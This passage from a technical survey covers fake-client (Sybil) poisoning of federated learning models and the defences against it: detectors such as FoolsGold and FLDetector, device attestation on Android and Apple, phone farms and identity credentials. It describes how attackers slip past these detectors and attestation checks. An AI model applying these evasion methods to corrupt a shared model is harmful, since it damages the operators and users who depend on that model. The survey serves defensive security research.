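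A newer attack makes the outcome less conspicuous by promoting an item only to certain users. Yan, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Spattack*, give the example of marketing health supplements to older users. The attacker knows the public model and item embeddings but nothing about individual users, so it identifies the target group by items they are likely to buy, such as medicines and walking sticks.

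In Spattack, each malicious client invents some users who have interacted with the chosen items and others who have interacted with random items. The client trains an embedding for each user, then adjusts the promoted item so that it scores high with the first group and low with the second. The two groups are hard to separate because people outside the target audience also interact with the chosen items, as when younger people buy medicine. Spattack therefore pushes the two sets of embeddings apart and adds similar items to the chosen ones to describe the audience more precisely.

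On three datasets, Yan and colleagues report strong promotion to the intended audience and little effect on other users, even when only 0.1% of users were malicious. They don't specify whether the malicious clients are fake or compromised, but a fake client could carry out the attack, since all the user data it needs is synthetic.

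## Detecting fake clients from their updates

A server that knows nothing about its clients can still look for signs that an update didn't come from honest training. To identify malicious clients, detectors compare an update with those of other clients in the same round, with the same client's earlier updates, or with the results of training on the server's own data.

The server can learn little from a single update, because honest clients hold different data. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) point out in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* that a client's updates also vary from round to round, because SGD samples batches at random, and that smaller batches increase this variation. The server therefore can't assume that an erratic client is malicious, or that two similar updates came from similar data.

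### The trade-off between damage and visibility

In a round of 100 clients with plain averaging, a fake client that sends an update of length 10 moves the model by 0.1. Ten fakes that each send an update of length 1 in the same direction move it as far. One such fake can do the same over ten rounds if the honest clients' updates don't counteract its own. An attacker can make each update smaller by using more fakes or more rounds.

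Sending one very large update takes little effort, but norm clipping can shrink it and Multi-Krum can discard it. Many small, identical updates avoid both problems, but they look suspicious because honest clients that train on different data with random batches would almost never send identical updates. The attacker can vary the updates to hide the copying, but the variation does nothing to damage the model and uses up part of the norm the server allows.

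### FoolsGold: looking for clients that are too similar

FoolsGold is a defence that relies on fake clients with a common goal resembling one another more than honest clients do. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2020), in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, designed it for targeted poisoning after finding that other aggregation rules failed when there were many fakes. In their tests, ten honest clients each held one digit from MNIST, and up to nine fakes labelled 1s as 7s. Only one honest client had any real 1s, so two fakes could outweigh it under plain averaging. Median and Trimmed Mean also failed as the number of fakes grew. Multi-Krum did especially badly, even though it was given the number of fakes, because the honest updates differed so much that it discarded them instead of the fake ones.

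FoolsGold adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far. If hᵢ is the total for client i, the similarity between two clients is the cosine of the angle between their totals:

similarity(i, j) = hᵢ · hⱼ / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖)

A value of 1 means that the totals point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. FoolsGold uses the angle because an attacker can change the length of an update without changing its purpose. It can also give more weight to the parameters that most affect the model's output.

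Totals are more informative than single updates. Suppose that a model has two parameters and three clients, two of them fake:

| Client | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake A | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (4, 0) |
| Fake B | (2, −1) | (2, 2) | (4, 1) |
| Honest client | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 4) |

In round 1, fake A is more similar to the honest client (0.8) than to fake B (0.6). When the server compares the totals, the similarity between the two fakes rises to 0.97, while the honest client's similarity to A is only 0.24 and to B only 0.47.

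The server next finds each client's highest similarity to any other client, which is 0.97 for both fakes and 0.47 for the honest client. A step called pardoning protects honest clients that happen to resemble a fake. When a client's highest similarity is lower than that of the client it is being compared with, the server multiplies the similarity between them by the lower value divided by the higher one. The honest client's 0.47 therefore becomes 0.47 × 0.47 / 0.97, or 0.23.

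Each client's weight is 1 minus its highest remaining similarity, which gives 0.03 for each fake and 0.77 for the honest client. The server divides all the weights by the largest one, so they become 0.04, 0.04 and 1. Finally, it replaces each weight α with

κ · (ln(α / (1 − α)) + 0.5)

and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. With κ = 1, the value used in the experiments, any weight below about 0.38 becomes 0 and any weight above about 0.62 becomes 1. Both fakes in the example end up with no influence.

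The last step matters when there are many fakes. If 990 fakes each kept a weight of 0.04, together they would count as much as about 40 honest clients. When Fung and colleagues tested 990 fakes against ten honest clients, the attack succeeded without this step but failed with it.

FoolsGold also worked when clients had similar data. With five fakes and ten honest clients, the attack changed the model's label for less than 1% of the targeted images on both MNIST and a dataset of faces, for every mix of data the researchers tried. A single malicious client can get past FoolsGold because no other client sends similar updates. The researchers added Multi-Krum, set to expect one malicious client, to address this.

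Most of these experiments compared only the updates from the current round and gave every parameter equal weight. Fung and colleagues tested the update history and the weighting separately. Adding the history stopped an attack that used very noisy updates and had succeeded without it.

### What it costs to avoid looking similar

Fung and colleagues also tested FoolsGold against attackers who know how it works. In one test, pairs of fake clients added opposite disturbances to their updates, which made the updates look different but cancelled out in the sum. The attack worked when the server compared all the parameters but failed when it compared only the most influential 10% or fewer, because the disturbances were in parameters that had little effect on the model. However, when the server compared only 1% of the parameters, honest clients' updates began to look alike and accuracy fell.

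In another test, two fake clients calculated how similar their updates were to each other and sent poisoned ones only when the similarity was below a chosen threshold. FoolsGold detected them when the threshold was above 0.27. At lower thresholds they escaped detection but had to send harmless updates more often. Fake clients that send poison only a quarter of the time must outnumber the honest clients opposing them by four to one to match their influence.

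An attacker with enough fake clients can defeat FoolsGold, but it is hard to choose the number of fakes and the threshold without knowing how many honest clients there are or what data they hold. DarkFed later got a backdoor past FoolsGold by keeping its fake clients' updates at right angles to one another.

Xie and colleagues didn't test PoisonedFL against FoolsGold. FoolsGold should easily catch the attack in its original form, because the fake clients all send the same update in each round, so their similarity would be exactly 1.

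### FLDetector: predicting the next update

*FLDetector* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) compares each client's update with that client's earlier ones, not with other clients' updates. An honest client trains on the same data each time, so changes in its update should be predictable from changes in the global model. A malicious client that invents its updates need not follow this pattern.

The server predicts client i's update in round t as

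predicted gᵢ(t) = gᵢ(t−1) + H · (w(t) − w(t−1))

H is a matrix that describes how updates change when the model's parameters change. H is hard to calculate exactly, so the server estimates it from recent changes in the global model and in the combined update. To save work, the server uses the same H for every client.

Each client's suspicion score is the average distance between its predicted and actual updates over a set number of past rounds. The server uses a statistical test to decide whether the scores form more than one group. If they do, it divides the clients into two groups and treats the group with the higher average score as malicious. It then removes those clients and restarts training with the rest. A robust aggregation rule handles any malicious clients that remain.

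Suppose that the model has one parameter, which has just moved enough to lower a typical update by 0.02:

| Client | Previous update | Predicted update | Actual update | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest client | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Fake that reverses direction | −0.90 | −0.92 | 0.90 | 1.82 |
| Steady fake | −0.90 | −0.92 | −0.90 | 0.02 |

FLDetector scores clients only on how predictable their updates are. It easily catches the fake client that reverses direction, but it gives the steady fake client a lower score than the honest client, whose update varies with the random batch, even though the steady fake client pushes the model the wrong way every time.

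Zhang and colleagues tested FLDetector against one untargeted attack, three backdoor attacks and some attacks adapted to it. They report that it matched or outperformed the other detectors and that the final models were as accurate as models trained without an attack. FLDetector missed all the fake clients in PoisonedFL, a later attack, because they send steady updates from round to round. The Sybils in Zhu and colleagues' attack should also be hard for it to catch. They train normally on altered images, so their updates change with the global model as honest updates do.

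Fed-ADR, the defence proposed in *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, predicts updates with the same equation and differs mainly in what the server does after detecting fake clients. The server bans them, marks the affected rounds as compromised and tries to repair the model so that training can continue without starting again.

### Detectors designed to catch PoisonedFL

PoisonedFL gets past FLDetector because its updates are consistent, so Xie and colleagues designed two detectors that treat consistency as suspicious. One of them, GMM-Sign, counts how many parameters in a client's update change sign from one round to the next and averages the count over recent rounds. The original PoisonedFL never changes a sign, so its fake clients have a count of zero, while honest clients have higher counts.

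GMM-Magnitude measures how close each client's update is to its nearest neighbours. If there are m fakes, it averages the squared distance to the m − 1 closest updates, again over recent rounds. The fakes send identical updates, so they score zero too. The researchers gave the server the exact m, which it wouldn't normally have.

Both detectors fit two overlapping bell curves (a Gaussian mixture model, or GMM) to the clients' scores and flag the group with the lower average. They flag nobody if the gap between the two averages is smaller than the spread within each group. If they flag a group, the server removes those clients and trains a new model from scratch.

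On CIFAR-10, both detectors accurately identified the fake clients in the original PoisonedFL attack, whether the server used Median, Trimmed Mean or norm clipping. An adapted version of the attack evaded both detectors and still reduced the model's accuracy to nearly that of random guessing.

These detectors would be risky to rely on even against other attacks. GMM-Sign flags clients with steadier updates, while FLDetector flags clients whose updates are harder to predict. If the fake clients' updates changed direction more often than the honest clients' updates did, GMM-Sign would remove the honest clients. An operator therefore has to guess what kind of attack to expect, or run both detectors and accept that each may remove honest clients.

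### When most clients are malicious

If 60 clients send one kind of update and 40 send another, the server can't tell from the numbers alone which group is honest. Methods that favor the larger group fail once malicious clients are in the majority, which is a realistic concern if fake clients are easy to create. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) points out that a random sample can also contain mostly malicious clients even when they are a minority overall. If 40% of a large population is malicious, this happens in about 17% of rounds with ten clients, but in less than 2% of rounds with 100.

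A defence that works when most clients are fake needs a way to tell fake clients from real ones that doesn't depend on which group is larger. FoolsGold uses the similarity between the fake clients' updates. *FedLAD* (Xiong, Dong et al., 2025) uses redundancy, on the theory that the server doesn't need any model it could construct from the others.

In FedLAD, the server writes each client's local model as a row of numbers in a matrix. It then uses Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, to find a set of linearly independent models, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. It averages these models with equal weight and discards the rest. Because the calculation is slow for large models, the researchers also developed a version that splits the matrix among several processors.

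Xiong and colleagues tested FedLAD on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and AG_NEWS, a collection of news articles, with 20% to 80% of clients malicious. The malicious clients mislabelled some of their data to make the model confuse particular classes. The researchers report that the attack's success rate was low throughout this range. They claim high model accuracy only when up to 50% of clients are malicious, but describe the method as still effective at 70% on some datasets, including AG_NEWS.

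The theory behind FedLAD doesn't fully explain these results. The researchers prove that discarding a redundant model doesn't change which models the server could construct from the rest, but an average also depends on which models go into it. Suppose two honest clients send (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a malicious client sends (10, 10). Any two of these are independent and can produce the third, so redundancy gives no reason to discard the malicious one.

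Redundancy is also an unreliable sign of malice in a large model. If a few hundred clients separately train a model with a million parameters, the resulting models will almost certainly be linearly independent, so FedLAD would keep every client, including the malicious ones. It would reduce a group of exact copies to a single model, but it could keep all the fakes if they differed even slightly from one another.

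Several other methods judge updates against a standard supplied by the server. In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, the server trains on its own data and rejects updates that are at too wide an angle to the direction in which its own model improves. A second filter checks how each update changes the loss, a measure of the model's error. The paper notes that a filter based only on angle would let through a very large update whose angle was just within the permitted range.

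*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) assumes only that each round includes at least one honest client. The server scores all the updates with a stand-in for the true loss and uses only the best. The assumption about clients is very weak, but the method depends heavily on the stand-in. For example, if a server uses federated learning to train a keyboard model because it can't collect what people type, it may not have good enough data to score the updates.

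SafeFL, the method in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), tries to avoid this problem by generating a dataset during training and using it to detect malicious clients. *Mitigating Malicious Attacks in Federated Learning via Confidence-aware Defense* (2024) instead scores each client's model by confidence, and reports higher accuracy than existing methods when 25%, 50% or 75% of clients are malicious. Both methods remove the need for an honest majority only if their scores are reliable, and an attacker would have every reason to try to fool them.

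### Honest clients that look suspicious

Detectors make different mistakes depending on what they look for. Rules that reject outliers tend to exclude honest clients with unusual data, such as someone who types in a rare dialect. FoolsGold is more likely to exclude clients with ordinary data, because many other clients resemble them. In one of Fung and colleagues' experiments, on network traffic records, it wrongly flagged an honest client as colluding with the only attacker. Pardoning reduces such errors. When the researchers switched it off in a test with several attacks on the same class, the model became worse at recognising that class.

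FLDetector can also misjudge honest clients with unusual data, since it uses the same matrix H to predict every client's updates. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) tested FLDetector separately and found it inaccurate in many cases. The paper attributes this to uneven data, which makes honest and malicious updates hard to tell apart. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* says that existing detectors often misclassify honest clients, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks occur together.

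A detector with a low error rate can still flag mostly genuine clients if fakes are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine clients. In a test with 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fakes, it would flag about 238 fakes and 12 genuine clients. In a service with a million genuine clients and 5,000 fakes, it would flag 4,950 fakes and 10,000 genuine clients, so about two-thirds of the clients it flagged would be genuine. Experiments with a high proportion of fakes therefore make detectors look more useful than they would be on a large service where fakes are rare.

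Waiting until after an attack can make detection more accurate. FLForensics, the method in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, starts with an input that the finished model misclassified and traces the error back to malicious clients. It identified them perfectly or almost perfectly in all the paper's experiments. A simpler version that used only the misclassified input wrongly flagged more than 10% of honest clients on CIFAR-10. However, FLForensics can't prevent the first failure, and someone has to notice it. The server also has to store information from training.

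### Short histories and new identities

Many of these methods need several updates from the same client. FLDetector predicts an update from the one before it, and GMM-Sign compares signs in consecutive rounds. If the server picks a tenth of the clients at random in each round, a client has a 1% chance of being picked in both of two consecutive rounds. When Xie and colleagues tested FLDetector, they therefore had every client take part in 300 rounds of detection before the real training began.

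Relying on each phone's past updates isn't practical with a very large number of phones. If a server picks 1,000 phones out of a million in each round, each phone takes part about once in 1,000 rounds. By the time it returns, the global model may have changed so much that its previous update is little help in predicting its next one. The server could use FoolsGold on a single round, as Fung and colleagues did in most of their tests, but it would lose the history that helps against noisy or deliberately varied updates.

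Storage and computing time are further obstacles. The running total for one client takes as much space as an update, so storing totals for ten million devices would take about 56 TB with a model the size of Gboard's in 2019. The server could save space by keeping only the most important parameters. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes that the number of comparisons in FoolsGold grows with the square of the number of clients. Fung and colleagues' program processed the 1,225 pairs in a round with 50 clients in under 1.5 seconds, but a round with 6,500 clients has about 21 million pairs.

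Even a long client history doesn't help the server if an attacker can discard it by rejoining under a new identity. Fung and colleagues call fake clients that do this "churners", and designed FoolsGold only for fakes that stay. On a service that requires only phone verification, replacing 240 banned fakes would cost about $62 at the average American price. Giving new clients less influence would make this harder, but it would also reduce the contribution of honest newcomers. On an anonymous system, the server can't ban a client from later rounds.

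If the server removes fake clients and restarts training, an attacker with plenty of replacements could delay the model indefinitely, even if the server caught every fake. Each restart discards the training done so far. Fung and colleagues showed another way to waste an operator's resources, which they call training inflation. Servers often stop training when updates become small or the error on test data stops falling. With ten honest clients, five fakes disturbed the model enough to prolong training for as long as the attacker wanted. The fakes could also shrink their updates to almost nothing and let training finish before the operator became suspicious.

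### Hidden updates

Secure aggregation rules out all the detectors described here, because they need each client's individual update. Fung and colleagues explicitly assume that the operator doesn't use secure aggregation.

An operator who can't read individual updates could still shrink the model's total change, which requires only the initial and final global models. Xie and colleagues tried this against PoisonedFL, but the error rate remained high. Checking individual clients without reading their updates would require other evidence, such as a cryptographic proof that a hidden update meets certain conditions.

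## Verifying that a client is a real device

A server can check a client before it joins, even if secure aggregation will later hide its updates. In device attestation, the server requests a statement about the phone's hardware and software, signed with a key that the phone's hardware protects. An emulator has no such key. If the check works, an attacker needs fifty phones to run fifty fake clients, instead of one computer.

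### From challenge to admission

Android's version is key attestation. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* and a guide by A-SIT Plus, an Austrian developer of attestation software, describe the procedure:

1. The server sends the app a random challenge that it will accept only once. Otherwise an attacker could record one phone's attestation and reuse it for other clients.
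2. The app asks the phone's secure hardware to create a private key and a matching public key. This hardware is either a protected area of the main processor or a separate security chip, and the private key never leaves it.
3. The secure hardware issues a certificate for the public key and signs it with an attestation key. The certificate contains the challenge, the phone's boot state and the identity of the app.
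4. The app sends the server this certificate and the others in its chain. Each certificate in the chain signs the next, starting from a root certificate that Google publishes.
5. The server verifies every signature, looks up every certificate on Google's revocation list, and compares the challenge, boot state and app with what it expects. Only then does it admit the client.

The boot state shows whether the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, is locked and whether it loaded an unmodified system. The server has to check this before relying on the app's identity, because the secure hardware gets that identity from Android, and a modified Android could supply a false one. Google tells developers to run the checks on a separate server, since a compromised phone could fake a passing result.

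Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* describes a similar procedure, App Attest. The app creates a key in the Secure Enclave, the security hardware in Apple's devices, and gets an attestation for it from Apple. The operator's server checks that the certificates lead back to Apple's root certificate and that the attestation was made for the right app and in response to the server's challenge. The server then stores the public key.

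From then on, the app can sign requests with the private key. Apple calls a signed request an assertion. Each assertion includes a counter that must be higher than the previous one, so an attacker can't reuse an old assertion. A federated learning server could require an assertion with every update. This would tie the update to a phone that had passed the check, but it wouldn't prove that the update came from real training.

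In 2026, Apple extended App Attest to Macs running macOS 27 and added new signals in iOS 27 (*Secure your apps with App Attest*, 2026). Apple's instructions now include checks on the app's version and on how the user obtained it, so a server can reject a copy that was signed with developer tools rather than downloaded from the App Store.

### Why emulators fail

An emulator can imitate any detail about a phone that software reports, such as its model name or battery level. A check based only on such details is weak because the person running the emulator controls them. A hardware-backed check requires a signature from a key that this person doesn't have.

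Android also has software-only attestation for older phones without the necessary hardware. It produces the same type of certificate but signs it with a key written into Android's public source code, so anyone can forge one. A server can recognise these certificates because they don't chain back to Google's root certificate. The emulators that Cao and Gong cite, such as NoxPlayer and Android-x86, run on ordinary computers and would normally fail this check.

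Developers who don't want to examine certificates themselves can use Play Integrity, a Google service that checks the device and the app and returns a verdict. Google (2024) announced that the service would rely more on hardware-backed signals, to make attacks harder and more expensive. The change reached all apps using the service in May 2025. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* sets out the new requirements:

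| Verdict | Requirement on Android 13 or later | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A physical device with key attestation | A phone with a modified operating system, or one acting as a proxy for an emulator |
| Device | A certified device with a locked bootloader and the manufacturer's operating system | A genuine phone with old security flaws |
| Strong | The same, plus a security update within the last year | A genuine, recently updated phone in a farm |

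The basic verdict is too weak to enforce one phone per client in federated learning, because Google can't rule out that the phone is responding on behalf of a virtual one. The device verdict is the lowest that excludes this. Google's own product for playing Android games on a computer gets a separate verdict for virtual devices, and a server can reject clients with that verdict.

On Android 12 and earlier, Play Integrity relies only partly on hardware. Google's sample code for apps that want a consistent standard therefore requires the strong verdict on those versions and the device verdict on newer ones.

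Google reports that apps using Play Integrity features have 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. This is weak evidence of how well the check keeps out fake clients, because apps that adopt it may also have better security in other ways.

### What Google, Apple and Meta disclose

The clearest public account of attestation in a production federated system is still the 2019 paper by Bonawitz and colleagues. They claim only "some protection" against poisoning through compromised devices, and they don't address farms of uncompromised phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite SafetyNet, the Google attestation service that Play Integrity later replaced, for their assumption that production systems keep Sybils out.

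Google's newer publications focus on attestation in the opposite direction, in which the server proves to phones what software it is running. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google uses in production to compute statistics. Phones send encrypted data to trusted execution environments, as they do in Gboard's newer training system. Before uploading, a phone checks that the encryption key comes from a program listed in a public log. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that these protections don't stop someone from injecting Sybil inputs.

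In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) are most concerned with a different use of Sybils (fake clients), in which a malicious operator invents users to expose a real one. If the system releases only the sum of 1,000 people's numbers, the operator can submit 999 zeros, so the total is the remaining person's number. Google's defense is differential privacy, which limits the effect of each upload and adds random noise, so that the result reveals little about a real user even if everyone else is fake.

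This protects the user's privacy but not the accuracy of the result. The system Cheu and colleagues describe treats every upload as a separate unit, so an attacker's total influence still grows with the number of uploads.

Google's latest statement, *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026), also focuses on the server. It describes a system that combines server attestation with a new form of secure aggregation in which each phone sends its data in a single message. Android's SafetyCore service will use the system to measure how well its safety features work. The statement doesn't mention attesting the phones.

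In *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023), Apple researchers propose a design that checks devices. Each device decides at random whether to contribute and sends its data through an anonymising channel. Anonymous authentication limits each device to one contribution per collection. The paper presents an architecture, so it doesn't establish what Apple runs today. Eichner and colleagues note that Apple hasn't published the device or server code for its existing federated system, so outsiders can't inspect how it admits devices.

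Meta's system, Papaya, uses trusted execution environments on the server for both analytics and model training, according to Cheu and colleagues. *Papaya Federated Analytics Stack* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2025) lists poor accuracy, inflexibility and difficulty with scale as the limits of existing federated analytics systems, but doesn't include fake devices.

### What a pass leaves open

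Attestation covers the hardware, the operating system and the app, but not the training data. In Google's 2019 system, the training program used examples stored by each app, such as records of which suggestions a user accepted. Someone who kept accepting the same suggestion would create misleading training data on a phone that passed every check.

Even so, an attacker whose device passes verification is limited to data poisoning, because the genuine app on an unmodified phone won't send the made-up updates that MPAF and PoisonedFL require.

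A client that passes verification can still poison the model. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) demonstrates this with medical records, though it checked identities instead of devices. The identity check rejected every Sybil, including those that trained on real records with reversed labels. The researchers then reversed the labels of the largest genuine client and combined the updates by plain averaging. They measured the model by AUC, where random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Two of three runs ended at 0.886 and 0.874, but the third ended at 0.480. That run was already the weakest without an attack, at 0.830, so the experiment shows that a single admitted client can do serious harm but doesn't show that it usually will.

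An attacker can also compromise a phone after it passes the check. The boot state describes the system the phone loaded at startup, and malware can exploit a flaw later without changing it. Repeating the check in every round would catch a phone that had restarted with a modified system, but not necessarily one taken over while running. The strong verdict reduces this risk by requiring recent security updates, which fix known flaws.

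One device may also supply assertions for several clients. Apple's *Assessing fraud risk* explains that an altered app on an unmodified Apple device can't create valid assertions, but that an attacker who modifies the operating system might get around this and use a single compromised device to supply assertions to many users. An accepted answer in *How can a compromised device pass attestations*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, also describes one device producing attestations for altered copies of the app running elsewhere.

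On request, Apple gives an app's operator the approximate number of keys attested on a device for that app over the past 30 days. A high number is suspicious, but the count also rises when someone reinstalls the app, restores a backup or gives the device to another person, so an operator has to allow some extra keys. If a server allowed five keys per device and treated each as a separate client, an attacker who could use all five would need only a fifth as many devices as with one key per device.

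### Phone farms

An attacker can still pass even the strictest hardware check by buying real phones and running the genuine app on them.

Each fake client therefore needs a whole phone instead of a share of one computer, which raises its cost to about $25 by Shejwalkar and colleagues' estimate. Like emulators, farm phones can stay available all day, because their owner can leave them charging on Wi-Fi. In the earlier example of a million genuine phones that are available 5% of the time, an attacker would need 5,000 always-on fakes for a 9.1% share of a round, at a cost of $125,000, or 10,000 for a 16.7% share, at a cost of $250,000.

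These totals leave out power, space and the work of managing thousands of phones. A $25 phone may also be too old to receive security updates, in which case the attacker would have to buy a newer one if the server requires the strong verdict. But the phones keep some resale value, and their owner could use them against several services, so each attack may cost less than the purchase price.

Attestation is much more effective when combined with a limit on repeat participation. It gives a server that doesn't identify phones a reason to rely on each phone's own count of its contributions. Under the six-day limit for the English Gboard model, the roughly 340,000 fake clients needed for a 9.1% share would cost about $8.5 million in phones. This assumes that reinstalling the app or resetting the phone doesn't erase the count.

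A farm that runs the genuine app would also be limited to data poisoning. Data poisoning could be enough for a targeted attack, such as making a model confuse 1s with 7s, but ruining a large model this way would be much harder than with MPAF.

### Leaked keys and revocation

The scheme depends on attestation keys remaining secret. An attacker with a leaked key could sign statements about phones that don't exist, and the price of a fake client would fall back towards the price of an emulator.

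Leaks were serious under Android's original arrangement because revoking a leaked key also affected all the honest owners whose phones shared it. *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) explains that manufacturers had to install a batch key from Google on every new device with Android 8.0 or later. At least 100,000 devices had to share each batch key so that nobody could use it to identify a single phone, according to *Attestation key provisioning server choice precisions for the noob that I am*, a thread on the forum of the Android-based system GrapheneOS.

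Google finds leaked keys by analysing attestations in use, searching public sites and receiving reports from researchers. It typically revokes them within several days, but may take longer when many devices are affected or when it can first give them new keys securely. Google's earlier system trained the English Gboard model at about 100 rounds a day, so fake clients with a leaked key could take part in about 500 rounds before a revocation on the fifth day. The server would then refuse them if it checked the revocation list again after they first joined. If secure aggregation had hidden their updates, the server couldn't remove their earlier contributions.

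Newer phones use remote provisioning instead, in which Google's servers issue certificates for keys that the phone creates. Phones that launch with Android 16 support only this method. Google says that leaks of attestation keys affect only the older method, and that it can now revoke the key of a single device.

Google also introduced a new root certificate in February 2026, and phones with remote provisioning were due to use it exclusively by 10 April. Older phones with factory keys stay on the old root. A server that accepted only the new root would reject leaked factory keys, but also every phone that still depends on a factory key.

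### Who is left out

Stricter checks exclude more genuine users. When Google added the one-year update rule to the strong verdict, it estimated that about 14.5% fewer phones with Android 13 or later would receive that verdict. For the device verdict, the estimated effect of the new rules was only 0.4%. Google warns that these are averages and that some apps would see larger changes.

Phones excluded because they no longer get updates tend to be older and cheaper, so a model trained without them may serve their owners less well. An operator worried about phone farms has to weigh this against how much the update rule raises attackers' costs.

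Attestation can also fail on devices that should support it. One developer reported on the Apple Developer Forums that App Attest was unavailable on 352 of 153,791 devices, or 0.23%. Apple recommends treating an unexpected "unsupported" response as a sign of fraud. At the reported rate, a service with a million iPhones would get this response from about 2,300 of them, and the operator couldn't assume that all of those were malicious.

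Some clients have no suitable attestation at all:

- A web page can't use App Attest or Android key attestation, so a model that trains in a browser needs some other check.
- The cameras and routers that Mozaffari and colleagues discuss generally lack the keys that Google and Apple certify. Their manufacturers would have to build in an equivalent.
- On an iPhone, most app extensions can't use App Attest, according to Apple. Third-party keyboards are app extensions, so a keyboard that trained a next-word model couldn't attest from the extension itself. The main app would have to do it.

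Operators also come to depend on the platform owners. Play Integrity requires Google's Play Store and Play services on the device, and Google decides which devices count as certified. Google can also change the rules for everyone at once. After the changes of May 2025, Microsoft had to adjust the policies in Intune, its device-management service. *Changes to Google Play strong integrity for Android 13 or above* (Bennett, 2025) told customers that Microsoft would enforce the new requirement by 30 September.

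By default, an app can make 10,000 Play Integrity requests a day. Training the English Gboard model took roughly 660,000 contributions a day, so requesting a fresh verdict for each one would have required about 66 times the default limit. Developers who publish on Google Play can request a higher limit. An operator can also avoid the limit by verifying key attestations directly, but then has to keep up with revocations and new root certificates.

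### Linking a phone's contributions

Attestation can undermine the anonymity that led Google to use it. If a phone signs every update with the same attested key, the server can link all of that phone's updates. Apple instructs operators to store each key and associate it with a user, which suits an app with accounts but not an anonymous training system.

Android has several protections against tracking. One was to share a batch key among 100,000 phones. XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* reports that, under remote provisioning, each app receives a different attestation key, which the phone replaces regularly. Google also uses separate servers, so the one that verifies the phone doesn't see the attestation keys.

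These protections make it harder to count devices. If a phone can present a new key each time, an operator can't tell whether two attestations came from one phone or two. The Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* describes a variant that proves a phone's serial number or IMEI, the number that identifies it to mobile networks. That would let the operator tell phones apart, but it would also identify the phone to every service that received the attestation, and Android generally reserves the feature for privileged software such as device-management tools.

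Apple's 30-day count is a compromise, since it lets operators detect a device with many keys without giving them a permanent identifier for it. The anonymous authentication in the Apple researchers' design would go further by limiting each device to one contribution without revealing which device made it.

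## Verifying identity and limiting registrations

Attestation shows that a phone is real, but not who owns it. An attacker with 5,000 genuine phones passes as easily as 5,000 people with one phone each. To keep such an attacker out, the server has to check whether its clients belong to different parties, or at least make every extra identity expensive.

### Why one party can pose as many

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) studies networks of computers that know one another only through the messages they exchange. It shows that without a trusted authority to certify identities, one participant can present several identities, except under conditions that no large system could meet.

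Without an authority, a computer can test newcomers only by setting a task that a single machine couldn't complete for two identities at once. For example, it can send each newcomer a random number y and ask for values x and z such that a hash (a scrambled digest) of x, y and z ends in n zero bits. Newcomers can find these values only by trial and error, so every identity uses computing time.

Douceur proved two limits on such tests:

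- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can present at least ρ identities, rounded down.
- If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can present any number of identities, because the same machine can take one test after another.

Suppose a federated learning server sets a puzzle that takes the slowest eligible phone ten seconds. If clients solve the puzzle only when they register, even that phone could register 8,640 identities in a day. The server could instead give all the selected clients a new puzzle at the start of each round. That would limit how many places in the round one machine could fill, but an attacker whose computer is 500 times as fast as the phone could still run 500 fake clients at once.

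Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs q members to vouch for it, an attacker with q accepted identities can use them to add as many more identities as they like.

Federated learning has a central server, whose operator can act as the certifying authority or appoint one. The authority must still be able to tell whether two applicants are the same party. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for this, although certification is the most commonly proposed solution.

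Some services depend on an outside authority even though their designers didn't plan it. Douceur mentions a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the bodies that allocate addresses. A proposed privacy feature for IPv6, the newer address system, would have removed much of this protection against fake identities. Similarly, a service that requires a phone number relies on SIM prices and identification rules, which it doesn't control, to keep fake accounts expensive.

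### Ways to make identities scarce

An operator can choose among several methods, which differ mainly in what an attacker must pay for one more identity:

| Method | What the client receives, and from whom | What the server checks | Cost of an extra identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with an organisation | An account from the operator | The login | Setting up or taking over an organisation that passes vetting |
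| Signed credential | A signed statement from a body such as a licensing board | Signature, expiry date and revocation | Deceiving or corrupting the issuer |
| Anonymous token | A limited number of tokens from an issuer | That the token is valid and unused | Whatever the issuer requires, such as an account or a phone |
| Admission cap | A place from the server | How many newcomers it has already admitted | Waiting for a place |
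| Deposit | A receipt from whoever holds the money | That the client has paid and not forfeited the deposit | Lost interest, or the whole deposit if caught |
| Reputation | A score from the server | The client's past behaviour | Time spent behaving well |

### Credentials for hospitals

Contracts and credentials suit cross-silo systems, which have at most about a hundred members. Hospitals already hold licences from public authorities, so an operator can find out who they are before training starts. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* describes a system that admits only hospitals with such a credential:

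1. A hospital shows its licence and accreditation to an issuer, such as a health ministry or a licensing board.
2. The issuer signs a credential that contains the hospital's digital address, the issue date and an expiry date.
3. A program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, checks the credential and adds the hospital to a register.
4. In each round, the hospital trains on its own records, sends a hash of its update to the register and sends the update itself to the server.
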